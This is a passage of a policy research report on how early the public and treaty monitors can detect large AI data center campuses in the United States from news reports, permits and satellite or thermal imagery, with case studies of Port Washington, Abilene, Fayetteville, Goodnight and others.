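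| Kenosha, Wisconsin | May 2024 | November 2024 | 6 | Microsoft bought 240 acres |
| Boyce, Louisiana | December 2024 | May 2026 | 17 | Land clearing by August 2026 |
| DeForest, Wisconsin | March 2025 | October 2025 | 7 | Village dropped it in January 2026 |

The median delay is 14 months. Reporters chose these communities because of the secrecy, so the usual delay may well be shorter. In the two cases that had reached construction, the secrecy occurred during planning and ended before the reported work began. This is as expected, because a developer who needs a new zoning category or a tax district must first go before a public body. Even so, the public in Boyce had at most four months between the state's announcement and the first reports of clearing.

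Identifying the company behind a project took longer. In April 2025, two months after the Beaver Dam project was announced, a news report named Meta as the likely company behind it. Meta confirmed this in December.

Companies give ordinary commercial reasons for the secrecy. Wes Cummins, the chief executive of Applied Digital, which is building the Boyce campus, told NPR that a possible new site counts as inside information under securities law. An industry representative in Wisconsin said that companies don't want competitors to know where they are going or how fast. Both reasons matter much less once a deal is done, which helps explain why the secrecy tends to end before construction. A government hiding a site from treaty monitors would still have reason to keep it secret after that.

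American secrecy rules may loosen. Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have introduced bans on secrecy agreements, though by August 2026 only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). That month, Pennsylvania's governor banned the agreements for the agencies he oversees. Some local officials already do without secrecy agreements. For example, West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, posted its full agreement for a $10 billion data center online.

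### How Epoch AI uses these sources

Epoch AI's leads include news stories, other databases, company announcements and social media posts, but rarely permits. If staff can't determine the exact location from satellite images, they use AI tools to search for documents that contain an address. They also use AI tools to find and search local permit databases, with some checking by hand.

Permits are most useful to Epoch AI after it has found a site, because they can describe planned buildings before anyone clears the ground. Coverage depends on the local government, and some put no permits online. The Federation of American Scientists notes that other public databases built from permits and news vary in completeness and accuracy.

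AI tools should also make it easier to start from permits, as Cleanview does, and to repeat the search across thousands of counties, but they can't read records kept only on paper in a county office.

### Port Washington: a site in the news a year before clearing

The Port Washington campus near Milwaukee, which the developer Vantage is building for Oracle and OpenAI, is a well-documented example of a site that was identified early. Epoch AI expects it to reach 2,628,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, nearly 1.8 times the capacity of Colossus 2 in November 2026.

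The first detailed report came from a landowner. Rick Fellenz, a former town chairman with 25 acres, had twice refused to sell. He told the weekly *Ozaukee Press* that a buyer had 1,800 acres under contract for a data center, which a company called Cloverleaf Infrastructure would develop. He said owners had to sign NDAs, but he was presumably free to talk because he had rejected the offers. Ziehm's *Town land sought for sprawling data center* included Fellenz's account and the boundaries of the first phase. Details in the story date it to November or December 2024.

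Cloverleaf presented the plan to the city council on January 7, 2025. The same day, Ziehm reported in *Massive data center complex planned for Port* that the site would need a gigawatt or more of power and would mainly serve AI. The interval in the table runs from that day to January 2, 2026, Epoch AI's date for the first land clearing. The source for the land purchases is Duran (2025), *Denver-based data center company buys swaths of land in Port Washington*, and the source for the final attribution is a joint announcement by OpenAI, Oracle and Vantage Data Centers (2025).

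| Date | What happened | Time before clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Landowner describes the project to the local paper | About 13 months |
| January 7, 2025 | Developer presents it; paper reports power and AI use | 360 days |
| July 2, 2025 | Press reports that Vantage has bought 618 acres | 184 days |
| August 22, 2025 | Vantage files first stormwater application | 133 days |
| August 29, 2025 | Vantage files air permit applications | 126 days |
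| October 22, 2025 | OpenAI and Oracle confirm they will use the site | 72 days |
| December 11, 2025 | State grants stormwater coverage | 22 days |

The detection lag is −360 days from construction start and −227 days from the first stormwater application. An outsider who relied only on these state environmental permits would have had about four months' notice before clearing, while a reader of the local paper had almost a year. Construction Dive cites a Vantage post from December 18, 2025, about a groundbreaking ceremony that week. Using the post's date as the construction start changes the −360-day figure by only 15 days.

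Whether outsiders detected the site independently depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The January report tied the site to AI, but it relied on the developer's presentation and an interview with one of its executives. The earlier report was independent of the developer but didn't mention AI. A treaty monitor would have had little need for that detail, since a data center on 1,800 acres is worth watching whatever its stated purpose. If the earlier report counts, the independent detection lag was about −13 months. The campus still had no operating buildings on July 24, 2026, so the warning time is already more than 18 months even when measured from the January report.

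Several things made Port Washington easy to find. The same land had been in the news as a possible site for a microchip factory. Residents were angry that officials had signed NDAs for that project, so the city refused to sign one for the data center, according to Ziehm's *How a $15B data center campus ended up in Port*. Cloverleaf was also still looking for a company to buy the site. Even so, a resident told the television station TMJ4 that she knew nothing about the plans, and the council's agenda listed a closed session with the developer under the name Red Granite DevCo.

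### What a state could suppress

A government that wanted to hide a campus could remove most of these traces by assigning the land without a sale, exempting the project from permits, and ordering the utility and the press to keep quiet. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, points out that monitoring electricity use requires a utility's cooperation, which makes it less useful against an adversary. The site might not even need the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and notes that some naval reactors can generate that much.

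Farmers who had lost their land, construction workers and equipment suppliers would still know about a secret data center, and any of them could talk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists whistleblowers, accidental leaks and interviews as ways to find such sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds suppliers' records and argues that news reports and social media posts would be especially useful alongside inspections of suspect sites.

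But this kind of knowledge can stay local for a long time. Residents of Boyce heard rumors in late 2025 and couldn't confirm anything until the following spring, even though they were free to ask. In a country where publishing such a rumor could lead to prison, a foreign intelligence agency might hear it before any newspaper did. An agreement could require its members to share land, power and permit records with inspectors, which would help with declared sites, but a cheating state would leave its secret site out of those records.

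## What satellite images reveal, and how soon

Even if a government cancels public hearings and seals permit files, clearing several hundred acres changes how the land looks from above. To discover the site this way, someone has to look at a clear satellite image and recognize an AI data center. A clear image usually exists within days or weeks. It could go unexamined for any length of time, because satellites photograph nearly everything and analysts look mainly where they have a reason to. Recognizing the site can take more than a year, because builders install the equipment that best identifies an AI data center near the end of construction.

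### Waiting for a clear image

Most open-source work uses optical images, which are essentially photographs taken in daylight. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images in which each pixel covers a 10-meter square. Companies such as Vantor and Airbus sell images with pixels of 30 to 50 centimeters, sharp enough to show individual vehicles.

The table gives typical figures from *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity* (Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes SMART, a program run by the American intelligence services' research agency, IARPA, to develop software that finds large construction sites in satellite images.

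| Satellites | Pixel size | Typical gap between images | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 | 15–30 m | 15 days | Free |
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 5–10 days | Free |
| Planet | 3–5 m | 1 day | Paid |
| WorldView | 0.3–0.5 m | 1–6 months | Paid |

Epoch AI puts the gap between free low-resolution images at about three days. The gap is shorter toward the poles, where the strips that a satellite photographs overlap more. The WorldView gap is long mainly because these satellites photograph what customers order, and few customers order pictures of a site before construction begins. A customer who has already chosen a location can get images much more often. *Smartflow* (McVicar, Avant and colleagues, 2025), a paper by employees of the satellite company BlackSky, reports that the company offers up to 15 images a day between dawn and dusk.

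Sentinel-2's ten-meter pixels are fine enough to show land clearing. SMART's minimum construction site was 8,000 square meters, or 80 pixels. The 618 acres Vantage had bought at Port Washington by July 2025 would fill about 25,000 pixels.

Clouds lengthen the wait for a clear image. Suppose a satellite passes every 3 days and each pass has a 40% chance of clear sky. Getting a clear image then takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 passes. If construction starts just after a pass, the average wait is 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 days. If it starts at a random time between passes, the average is 6 days. The chance of ten cloudy passes in a row, which would leave no clear image for a month, is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%.

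In a rainy season with a 10% chance of clear sky, the average wait rises to 30 days and the chance of ten cloudy passes in a row rises to 35%. Real waits vary more than in this calculation because cloudy days tend to cluster.

Radar satellites can take images through cloud and at night because they send out microwaves. *Space-based Global Maritime Surveillance. Part I* (2020) reports that Italy's COSMO-SkyMed radar satellites can image an area several times a day in any weather, with a resolution of about a meter at best. Commercial operators now offer similar images. *Comparing Amplitude and Coherence Time Series*, Metcalf's article for a software vendor, uses radar images that the company ICEYE US took daily for two weeks in mid-2025. The satellites took them from nearly the same angle each time, which helps software detect small changes. The article's examples include irrigated fields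 but no data centers. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar among the sensors that researchers have yet to assess for tracking data centers.

The wait for a satellite image is a small part of the construction time. Even at Colossus 2, a 7.5-day wait would be only about 3% of the 233-day build.

### Searching a region and checking an address

Epoch AI's search of Madison County, Mississippi, shows how analysts can find a data center in satellite images. The analysts had read that Amazon had data centers in the county. They scanned it in Google Earth, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and zoomed in to find buildings that could be data centers. The buildings matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana, which confirmed the find. Epoch AI says its staff recognized the buildings quickly.

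However, the analysts already knew the company, the county and what the company's buildings look like, and some buildings at the site were already standing. They also had to search only Madison County, which covers about 1,900 square kilometers. The contiguous United States is more than 4,000 times larger. Epoch AI's accidental discoveries in New Albany, Ohio, are closer to finding a site from images alone, but those sites were in a business park where the analysts were already looking for a Meta data center.

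In May 2025, Nuño Sempere of the forecasting group Sentinel tested how much one person could learn on a small budget. His write-up on open-source intelligence (OSINT), *Very Early MVPs of AI OSINT* (Sempere 2025), describes a search for Stargate Abilene. The site was already public, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted photographs of the campus and named the town. Sempere's free Google Earth images dated from March 2021 and May 2023, so even the later one showed the land a year before clearing began.

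Sempere then paid $200 for a high-resolution image, which arrived an hour and a half later. It was the newest one available and dated from April 12. The ground texture and a cross-shaped feature matched video footage of the site, which confirmed the location.

Sempere described this as satellite analysis in "very easy mode", but the trial still ran into practical problems. Google Earth's images were at least a year old, and commercial sellers delivered one image at a time, after a delay. They charged $8 per square kilometer with a minimum order of 25 square kilometers, which made quick experiments expensive. Sempere concluded that satellite images are most useful for confirming clues from elsewhere, and that anyone who knows a site's approximate location can easily follow its construction.

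Old images are a problem even for people close to a project. In July 2024, the Memphis utility published a map of the substations at Colossus 1, drawn on a Google Earth image from April 2023.

At Sempere's price, one set of sharp images would cost roughly $15,000 for Madison County and about $65 million for the contiguous United States. The Federation of American Scientists quotes higher prices, from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, though a customer buying images of a whole country would presumably negotiate. To catch a fast builder, the searcher would have to buy a new set every month or two and pay people to examine it.

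The Federation of American Scientists says optical images suit tracking better than discovery because of their cost and because sellers make old images more readily available than new ones. Old images help an analyst reconstruct a timeline but not spot a site early. Cost and availability would matter little to a state with its own satellites, but the generic look of many data centers would still be a problem.

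Academic researchers also tend to start from an address. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) studies the very large data centers that cloud companies use. It matches known addresses to building outlines, then uses satellite and aerial images to check that each address falls on a building that could reasonably be one. According to the paper, some facilities may be too new to appear in the available images.

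More people are learning to track data centers with satellite images. In February 2026, for example, the Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, held a public webinar called *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking*. Local campaigners who check a nearby site every week could detect construction there much sooner, but they would normally need a reason to suspect the site first.

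Searching without a tip is slow even for a well-funded team. To train and test software, the SMART program needed people to mark every large construction site in its sample regions. Official databases of construction projects were often incomplete, unreliable or unavailable, so the annotators looked through years of Google Earth images, a process Goldberg and colleagues call tedious and costly. One region of about 400 square kilometers around Dubai contained more than 250 construction sites from 2014 to 2021. A monitor searching that region for a secret AI campus would have had to rule out nearly all of them.

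### Telling a data center from a warehouse

Cleared land shows that somebody has started a project, but not what kind. Factories, hospitals, solar farms and housing estates all begin with bare ground, and sometimes an owner clears land and then leaves it empty. The SMART program originally planned for annotators to label many detailed stages of construction. They could not do this reliably from the available images, so the program reduced the list to four broad phases: no activity, site preparation, active construction and completion.

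The table shows what an analyst can see as a campus goes up. The pixel sizes come from Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists.

| Visible sign | When it usually appears | Pixel size needed | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare ground | At the start | 10 m | Almost any large project |
| Large, flat roof | Around the middle | 10 m | Warehouse or factory |
| Substation | Late, unless one already existed | 50 cm | Any heavy user of electricity |
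| Rows of backup generators | Late | 50 cm | Few other buildings have so many |
| Banks of chillers or cooling towers | Late | 30–50 cm | Few other buildings need so much cooling |

The edges of a building are often more informative than its roof. If only trucks and loading areas surround a large building, the Federation of American Scientists treats it as a probable warehouse. At a data center, the backup generators along the walls look like long, thin boxes at regular intervals. Unlike chillers, they have no fans on top. Cooling towers have much larger fans than chillers. One Google building in Omaha has seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across.

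Even those fans are only about half as wide as a Sentinel-2 pixel, so the free images cannot show them. Analysts can find earthworks and large roofs in free images, but they need sharper ones to identify the equipment. They usually have to buy those one site at a time, so they must already have some reason to suspect a site.

Waiting for cooling equipment to appear uses up most of the warning time. At Stargate Abilene, the first building started running only 90 days after an image showed its chillers in place. An analyst who waited for the chillers before calling the site a data center would have had three months' warning out of a possible sixteen. Under Epoch AI's 150-day rule, an analyst would also have less than five months' warning if the cooling equipment arrived after the roof.

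Other designs besides Amazon's standard one also lack some of the usual signs. Water-cooled chillers are generally indoors, and substations in China and the Gulf often are too. Analysts can also misidentify visible equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI already knew that the building was a data center, so the mistake affected only its capacity estimate. At an unidentified site, a similar error could lead an analyst to take a data center for a factory, or the reverse.

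A trained analyst may become suspicious earlier. The Federation of American Scientists points out that images of the foundations can suggest how many rows of server racks a hall will hold. Another clue is a series of identical halls or a layout that a company has used before, and this was the main clue in Madison County. But a government that was building in secret could choose a new layout.

Outside information can eliminate the delay in identifying a site. When clearing began at Port Washington, readers of the local newspaper already knew what the land was for. Without a news story or permit, its purpose might have remained unclear until the generators and chillers arrived.

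Ordinary data centers share many features with AI data centers, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers satellites unlikely to tell the two apart. Few owners need hundreds of megawatts at one site for anything but AI, so a site's size is evidence of its purpose, though not proof. A state might also build underground to avoid satellites. The same survey lists geophysical sensing as a possible countermeasure, which agencies in several countries could use to look for underground construction.

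### Heat as a sign that a site is running

Thermal cameras measure the heat a building gives off. They are much more useful for working out when a data center started running than for finding the site early, since the building releases little heat until its computers are on.

SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a data center in Vineland whose first building looked ready before it was running. Ordinary images showed cooling units all over the roof, but thermal images from a drone showed that the units were uniformly cold. Someone relying on the ordinary images could have dated first operation too early and underestimated the warning time. Epoch AI also sometimes uses thermal images from drones to work out when a site has started operating.

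Drones have to fly close to the site, which a hostile government would not allow. Satellites can measure heat from orbit, though in less detail. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on March 30, 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects that to be enough to show useful features of a data center, but leaves testing to future research. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises the company's images to investors as independent evidence of when a facility goes live. This sales claim is plausible because a large campus releases nearly all the electricity it uses as heat.

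A running data center might also be recognizable by its steady temperature, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests may stay within a narrow range all day because the chips work around the clock. This could help monitors find an undeclared campus they had missed during construction. The warning time would by then be zero or negative, but the monitors could still demand an inspection.

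### Automated detection of construction

Software could shorten the search by checking every new image and flagging places that have changed. To judge how well this works, a treaty negotiator would want to know what share of new sites the software finds (its recall), how many false alarms it raises, and how soon after land is cleared it flags a real site. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to report these figures for data center construction.

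The SMART program's evaluation is close to what is needed for data centers, but it covers heavy construction in general. It measures recall, false alarms per unit of area, and the error in the estimated date of each construction phase. Goldberg and colleagues define these measures but leave the scores to a later publication.

*GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the systems built for the program. It searches large regions at 10-meter resolution, then examines each candidate at 2 meters to confirm it and estimate the phase of construction, which saves money on sharp images. The system's scores improved over 18 months, both on the training regions and on regions the program had kept secret from the developers.

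GeoWATCH would be a poor early-warning system in that form, though. For the wide search, the developers combined all the images from each type of satellite into one per year, which removes clouds but obscures when in the year a change happened. The combined image for 2025 would not have been ready until the end of December, more than two months after chips appeared to be running at Colossus 2. The software also discarded any candidate larger than 8 square kilometers, which could exclude some of the biggest planned campuses if the builder cleared all the land at once.

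BlackSky built another system for SMART. McVicar and colleagues report that it detects heavy construction in every major phase, including land clearing, and show examples from Jacksonville, Florida, and Christchurch, New Zealand. They give no figures for recall or false alarms. The software uses images from the beginning, middle and end of the period it examines, so it may recognize cleared land partly because later images show the building that followed. A monitor watching for new sites would not have those later images.

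More recent work tries to explain what the construction is for. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) turns SMART's labels into questions and answers for training an AI model that interprets both images and text. The dataset has 65,511 questions about single images and about 2.3 million comparisons between two images. The paper presents the data and a training method but no test results. One sample answer identifies a probable data center, but only after the building is complete.

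The most relevant published score is for recognizing data centers that already exist. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on Sentinel images of airports, power plants, data centers and other infrastructure. Data centers were among the easiest types to recognize, with an F1 score of 77.6%. F1 combines recall, the share of data centers the model finds, with precision, the share of its data center labels that are correct. If the two were equal, the model would miss about 22% of the data centers, and about 22% of its data center labels would be wrong.

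This is impressive for 10-meter images, but the test was much easier than a search. Each image was centered on a facility that volunteers had already marked on OpenStreetMap, a public map, and the model only had to choose among types of infrastructure. There was no category for warehouses, farmland or empty lots, which make up far more of the land a monitor would have to examine.

Even a system that rarely raises false alarms would raise many over a large area. Each image in the test covers 0.36 square kilometers, so it would take about 22 million to cover the contiguous United States. A system that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would raise about 22,000 false alarms. Epoch AI's database, by comparison, contains 99 sites worldwide.

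Companies already use automation for the easier job of following known sites. Vantor (2026) advertises software that checks whether a site looks active, whether major equipment is present and whether the buildings are growing, at locations customers choose. The Federation of American Scientists says automated discovery of data centers is still "primarily conceptual" because it would need many training images and a reliable way to exclude other industrial buildings. But the lack of published results is only weak evidence that automated discovery can't be done. IARPA paid for much of this research, and intelligence agencies would have little reason to publish how well their own versions work. AI models have also improved a lot since 2024 and could take over the tedious work of sorting through thousands of candidate images.

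How many false alarms a monitor can afford also depends on its budget. Checking 22,000 candidates with a $200 image each would cost about $4.4 million, far too much for most newsletters and nonprofits but a small sum for a government enforcing a treaty. Monitors could shorten the list considerably by considering only large areas of newly cleared ground. However, a sharp image taken soon after clearing would usually show only bare ground, so they would have to keep checking each remaining site until the equipment arrived or another source revealed the site's purpose.

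## Detection of large American campuses built on open land

The public has usually learned of the largest American campuses within a year of the first land clearing, mostly because the builder announced them. The table below covers six campuses, all new construction on open land. Four are already running, and in early November 2026 they accounted for about 19% of the IT power at the 96 sites Epoch AI covered.

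The clearing and operating dates come from Epoch AI's page for each campus. Epoch AI's date for Fairwater Wisconsin, April 16, 2026, comes from a Microsoft post on X and is ten weeks before the company's formal confirmation. An empty cell means no dated source supports an entry. "By", "at most" and "at least" mark cases where somebody may have identified the site earlier, which would shorten the lag and lengthen the warning. Fayetteville has two rows because its developer disclosed a data center there three years before the earliest known statement linking it to AI.

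| Campus | Clearing began | Earliest dated filing or vote | First public identification | User or owner named | First operation | Detection lag | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | May 31, 2024 | | By January 2025, OpenAI and partners (announcement) | January 2025 (OpenAI) | September 26, 2025 | At most 8 months | At least 8 months |
| New Carlisle | February 9, 2024 | | | By November 2025 (Anthropic) | June 23, 2025 | | |
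| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 14, 2023 | | By about spring 2024, Microsoft (announcement) | By about spring 2024 (Microsoft) | April 16, 2026 | At most about 10 months | At least about 23 months |
| Fayetteville, as a data center | April 9, 2023 | | August 2022, QTS (announcement) | | October 14, 2025 | −8 months | 38 months |
| Fayetteville, as an AI campus | April 9, 2023 | | By November 4, 2025, Epoch AI (independent) | By November 4, 2025 (Microsoft) | October 14, 2025 | At most 31 months | −3 weeks at worst |
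| Hyperion | December 20, 2024 | July 2024 | December 4, 2024, Meta and Louisiana (announcement) | December 4, 2024 (Meta) | Not yet | −16 days | 24 months so far |
| Goodnight | May 19, 2025 | August 2024 | By November 2025, Google (announcement) | November 2025 (Google) | Not yet | At most 6 months | At least 12 months so far |

Detection lags are available for five of the six campuses. If Fayetteville's detection is dated to its identification as an AI campus, the median lag is at most 8 months after clearing, with a range from 16 days before clearing to 31 months after it. The median warning time for the same five campuses is at least 12 months, with a range from −3 weeks to more than 24 months.

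If detection only requires knowing that someone was building a very large data center at Fayetteville, whatever its purpose, the median lag falls to at most 6 months and the median warning rises to at least 23 months. With so few sites, one date can change these figures a lot. If Crusoe's August 2024 county filings also count as a public identification of Goodnight, the median detection under this looser definition comes 16 days before clearing.

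Only one of the five identifications was independent, and it came eight days before the company's own announcement. The medians therefore reflect when American companies disclose their projects at least as much as how well outsiders search.

The blank cells for New Carlisle matter because it is one of the largest campuses now running. Epoch AI documents its construction in detail but gives no date for the first public mention. Even with that date, the mention could fall before or after the start of construction, because Epoch AI and DataCenterNews disagree by about seven months over when construction began. For example, a first mention in May 2024 would be three months after the start by Epoch AI's date but four months before it by DataCenterNews's date.

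The identification date for Fairwater Wisconsin is approximate. Oladimeji writes that Microsoft finished the first data center "just over two years" after announcing the project, which suggests it was announced in the spring of 2024. The press may have identified the site earlier. Microsoft had been developing the land since 2023, and Lockwood's *Mount Pleasant* cites an article in The Verge about claims that the company would put a data center there. The land was well known locally because the electronics manufacturer Foxconn had once planned to use it.

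### Abilene

The Abilene data center site is part of the Lancium Clean Campus, a development north of the city that has had a substation since 2022. In 2024, the substation was expanded and clearing began for the first two data center buildings.

Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* reports that within six months Crusoe had finished the first building's shell and was putting the roof on the second. So by about the end of 2024, anyone looking at the Clean Campus from above could have seen two enormous buildings under construction near a substation.

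The best-known user became public in January 2025, when OpenAI announced the Stargate Project with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. According to Baxtel, Crusoe built the Abilene data centers and leases them to Oracle, which runs them for OpenAI. An outsider could have identified the campus and its builder without knowing that Oracle or OpenAI was involved.

The location was public by January 2025 at the latest. Crusoe already had a smaller facility on the same campus, according to *Crusoe Energy / OpenAI Stargate, Rural working-class white*, from the online map project Urban Renewal Atlas, a fairly weak source. Epoch AI's methodology says that Abilene was in the group's older database of AI computing clusters before it started the current one. A dated trade or local report from the summer of 2024 may well exist, and it would cut the eight-month lag to a few weeks.

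Later histories can also put these events in the wrong order. Satellite images put the first clearing at the Abilene site almost eight months before the Stargate announcement. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, says the site broke ground within weeks after the announcement, which would make the lag negative. The mistake would also cut the apparent build time of the first building roughly in half, from 16 months to about 8.

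Detection lag counted from power hookup is a poor measure of how well anyone was looking. The public identified the campus two to three years after the 2022 substation, but for most of that time there was no construction to find. At Hyperion, the power stations for a 1.8-gigawatt load entered service around December 1, 2026, about two years after the public identified the site, so the lag is negative.

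The full size of the Abilene campus became public soon after the identity of its user. On March 18, 2025, Crusoe (2025) announced that construction had begun on six more buildings, for a total of eight buildings and 1.2 gigawatts. The first building has about an eighth of the computing capacity that Epoch AI now estimates for the campus. Someone who learned of the site in January 2025 had eight months before the first chips were fully running, and about 21 months before the last two buildings started operating.

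### Fayetteville

In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the developer QTS unveiled plans for a large data center campus in Fayetteville, south of Atlanta. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reports that the project was code-named Project Excalibur, that QTS paid $154 million for 615 acres of rural land, and that it envisioned up to 7 million square feet of data centers. Clearing for the first two buildings began on April 9, 2023. The campus's location and approximate scale were therefore public before construction started, but the public had no reason to connect the site with AI or Microsoft.

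In September 2025, Microsoft presented its Wisconsin campus as the first of a new design called Fairwater. Tom's Hardware reports that Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, added that several identical data centers were under construction elsewhere in the United States. The public still had to find out where they were.

Epoch AI launched its database on November 4, and the launch post listed "Microsoft Fayetteville" among the sites likely to pass a gigawatt of total power in 2026. SiliconANGLE (2025) covered Microsoft's announcement of the site on November 12, and Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI data centers, gives the same date. Epoch AI therefore publicly named the place and its user eight days before Microsoft did.

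Epoch AI doesn't explain in its launch post how it made the connection. Microsoft's remark about identical buildings would have helped anyone comparing satellite images of Wisconsin and Georgia, but a local tip or a permit would have helped too. Someone else may also have made the connection earlier, and a public report from before November 4 would shorten the 31-month lag.

By then the first two buildings were already running. Epoch AI estimates that they started on October 14, 2025, and Asianet Newsable also reports that the site began operating in October. Epoch AI identified the site 21 days after the estimated start date, and Microsoft announced it 29 days after. This is the only negative warning time among the six campuses, although the site was one of the slowest to be built. Clearing the land and constructing the first two buildings took 30 months, which gave outsiders more than enough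 time to identify it. They knew the location throughout and apparently lacked only a public reason to look at it as an AI site.

Although late, this identification still came before much of the campus's computing capacity was running. The first pair of buildings held about half of the present capacity, and the second pair did not start operating until June 14, 2026, more than seven months after Epoch AI's post. The post's forecast of about a gigawatt of total power in March 2026 was slightly too high. Epoch AI now estimates 636 megawatts of IT power, which would be at most about 950 megawatts of total power even with generous overheads.

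Microsoft's announcement of the site, which it calls Fairwater Atlanta, also left some questions open. Lockwood could say only that it "appears to be" west of Fayetteville, near a film studio. SiliconANGLE puts the site at 85 acres, about a seventh of the land QTS bought. In May 2026 Epoch AI saw shells going up for two more buildings on the QTS campus, but it doesn't know whether Microsoft will be the tenant.

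### Goodnight

Of the six sites, Goodnight, in the Texas Panhandle, comes closest to having been found by outsiders through paperwork. Crusoe developed the campus, as well as the one in Abilene, and Epoch AI's *Goodnight* projects that it will reach about 2 million H100-equivalents by late 2027. The table lists the main public traces in order. Cleanview's *Crusoe Goodnight Campus* gives the dates for the county filing, Google's announcement and the gas plant. The building registration is in the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Llano Building 1* (2025), and the last entry is from Baxtel's *Crusoe*.

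| Date | Public trace | Months from clearing |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Crusoe submits tax abatement papers to Armstrong County | −9 |
| May 19, 2025 | Clearing begins | 0 |
| August 21, 2025 | State registers "Llano Building 1", with a street address | 3 |
| November 2025 | Google announces a data center in the county | 6 |
| January 2026 | Crusoe applies for an air permit for a 933-megawatt gas plant | 8 |
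| September 2026 | Crusoe announces that it is developing the campus | 16 |

The county papers were the most informative early source. According to Cleanview, the building designs in them matched those of the Stargate project, so a reader who knew Crusoe's work at Abilene could have recognized the type of building nine months before anyone cleared land. New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix* describes a $29 billion AI campus of 1,030 megawatts, drawing on the earlier papers and the outlet's previous reporting. That capacity is very close to the 1,006 megawatts of IT power that Epoch AI now projects, though the layout has changed and the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

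The other records would have given much less notice. Trinetti (2026), in *Google's Goodnight Data Centers*, reports that Crusoe assembled the land between April and October 2025. Someone who watched only the county's land deeds would have had at most seven weeks' notice before clearing began, and Crusoe was still buying parcels months after clearing began. The state's building registration gave an exact address and the words "Data Center", but it came three months after the first clearing. It also used the project name Llano, so a search for "Goodnight" would have missed it.

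Epoch AI learned of the Goodnight campus from Aterio, a data provider, but doesn't say when. Aterio updates its subscription dataset daily and publishes a monthly summary, so its clients could have known about a project well before the public did. New Project Media's earlier reporting also seems to predate Crusoe's agreement to sell the project to Google. Outsiders therefore probably identified Goodnight independently, and probably before Google announced it. But without a dated public statement from either firm, the entry has to remain classified as an announcement, with November 2025 as the latest possible detection date. If a dated report from before November is found, Goodnight will become the second independent detection among the six.

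The state filings are also a poor guide to when work began. The registration for Building 1 lists a start date of August 25, 2025, more than three months after clearing. TheEnergyMag's *Crusoe Plans $1B Texas AI Data Center Expansion, Pursues Nuclear Power* (2026) uses state records to date construction of Buildings 3 and 4 to May 25 and June 15, 2026, but Epoch AI saw foundations and utility trenches for both in an image from December 23, 2025. The filings may cover only a later part of the work. An analyst who took the filing dates for Buildings 3 and 4 as the start of construction would make detection look about five months faster than it was.

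The length of warning for Goodnight will depend on when its first building starts operating. Epoch AI estimates that this will happen on December 15, 2026, three months after the completion date in a regulatory filing. Data Center Map, citing a community open house in September, says Crusoe expects to hand the first buildings to Google in early 2027. A pause in grid approvals could cause further delay. In August 2026 ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, stopped approving the powering up of new data centers of 75 megawatts or more. It is unclear whether the pause applies to Goodnight, because Cleanview places the campus on a neighboring grid, while Trinetti says ERCOT can cut its power supply.

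### Expansions next to known campuses

Meta announced Hyperion, its campus in rural Louisiana, before land clearing began, so the detection lag is negative. According to Blackridge Research's *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center*, Meta contacted the regional utility in January 2024, and parish leaders approved financing terms in July without full public disclosure of Meta's involvement. Meta and Louisiana Economic Development announced the project as an AI data center on December 4. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* dates the first clearing to December 20, while Cleanview puts it about two months after the announcement. The lag becomes four to five months if measured from the parish vote, and almost a year if measured from Meta's first contact with the utility.

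In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had quietly bought about 1,400 acres beside its existing 2,250 at Hyperion, an increase of more than 60%. Fortune's reporters spoke to half a dozen people at companies working on or around the site, and saw work already under way on the new land. This detection did not depend on an announcement by Meta, but its lag can't be calculated because the report doesn't establish when the work started.

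New Carlisle is a similar case with better dates. By February 9, 2026, Epoch AI could see in satellite images the outlines of a site for 14 more buildings just south of the existing ones. Amazon filed the air permit that covers them about three months later, in May, although permits usually reveal new American campuses before satellite images do. Epoch AI doesn't expect the buildings to run before March 2028, so the warning time would be about two years.

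These expansions were easier to find than a new campus because people were already watching the sites. Epoch AI buys images of New Carlisle every few months, and reporters had good reason to drive around Hyperion and talk to contractors. Under an arms agreement, secretly adding capacity at a declared site would therefore be riskier than the six-campus medians suggest. This attention would be less useful for detecting a separate site in another county, where nobody had a reason to look.

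### Finding a site and naming its user

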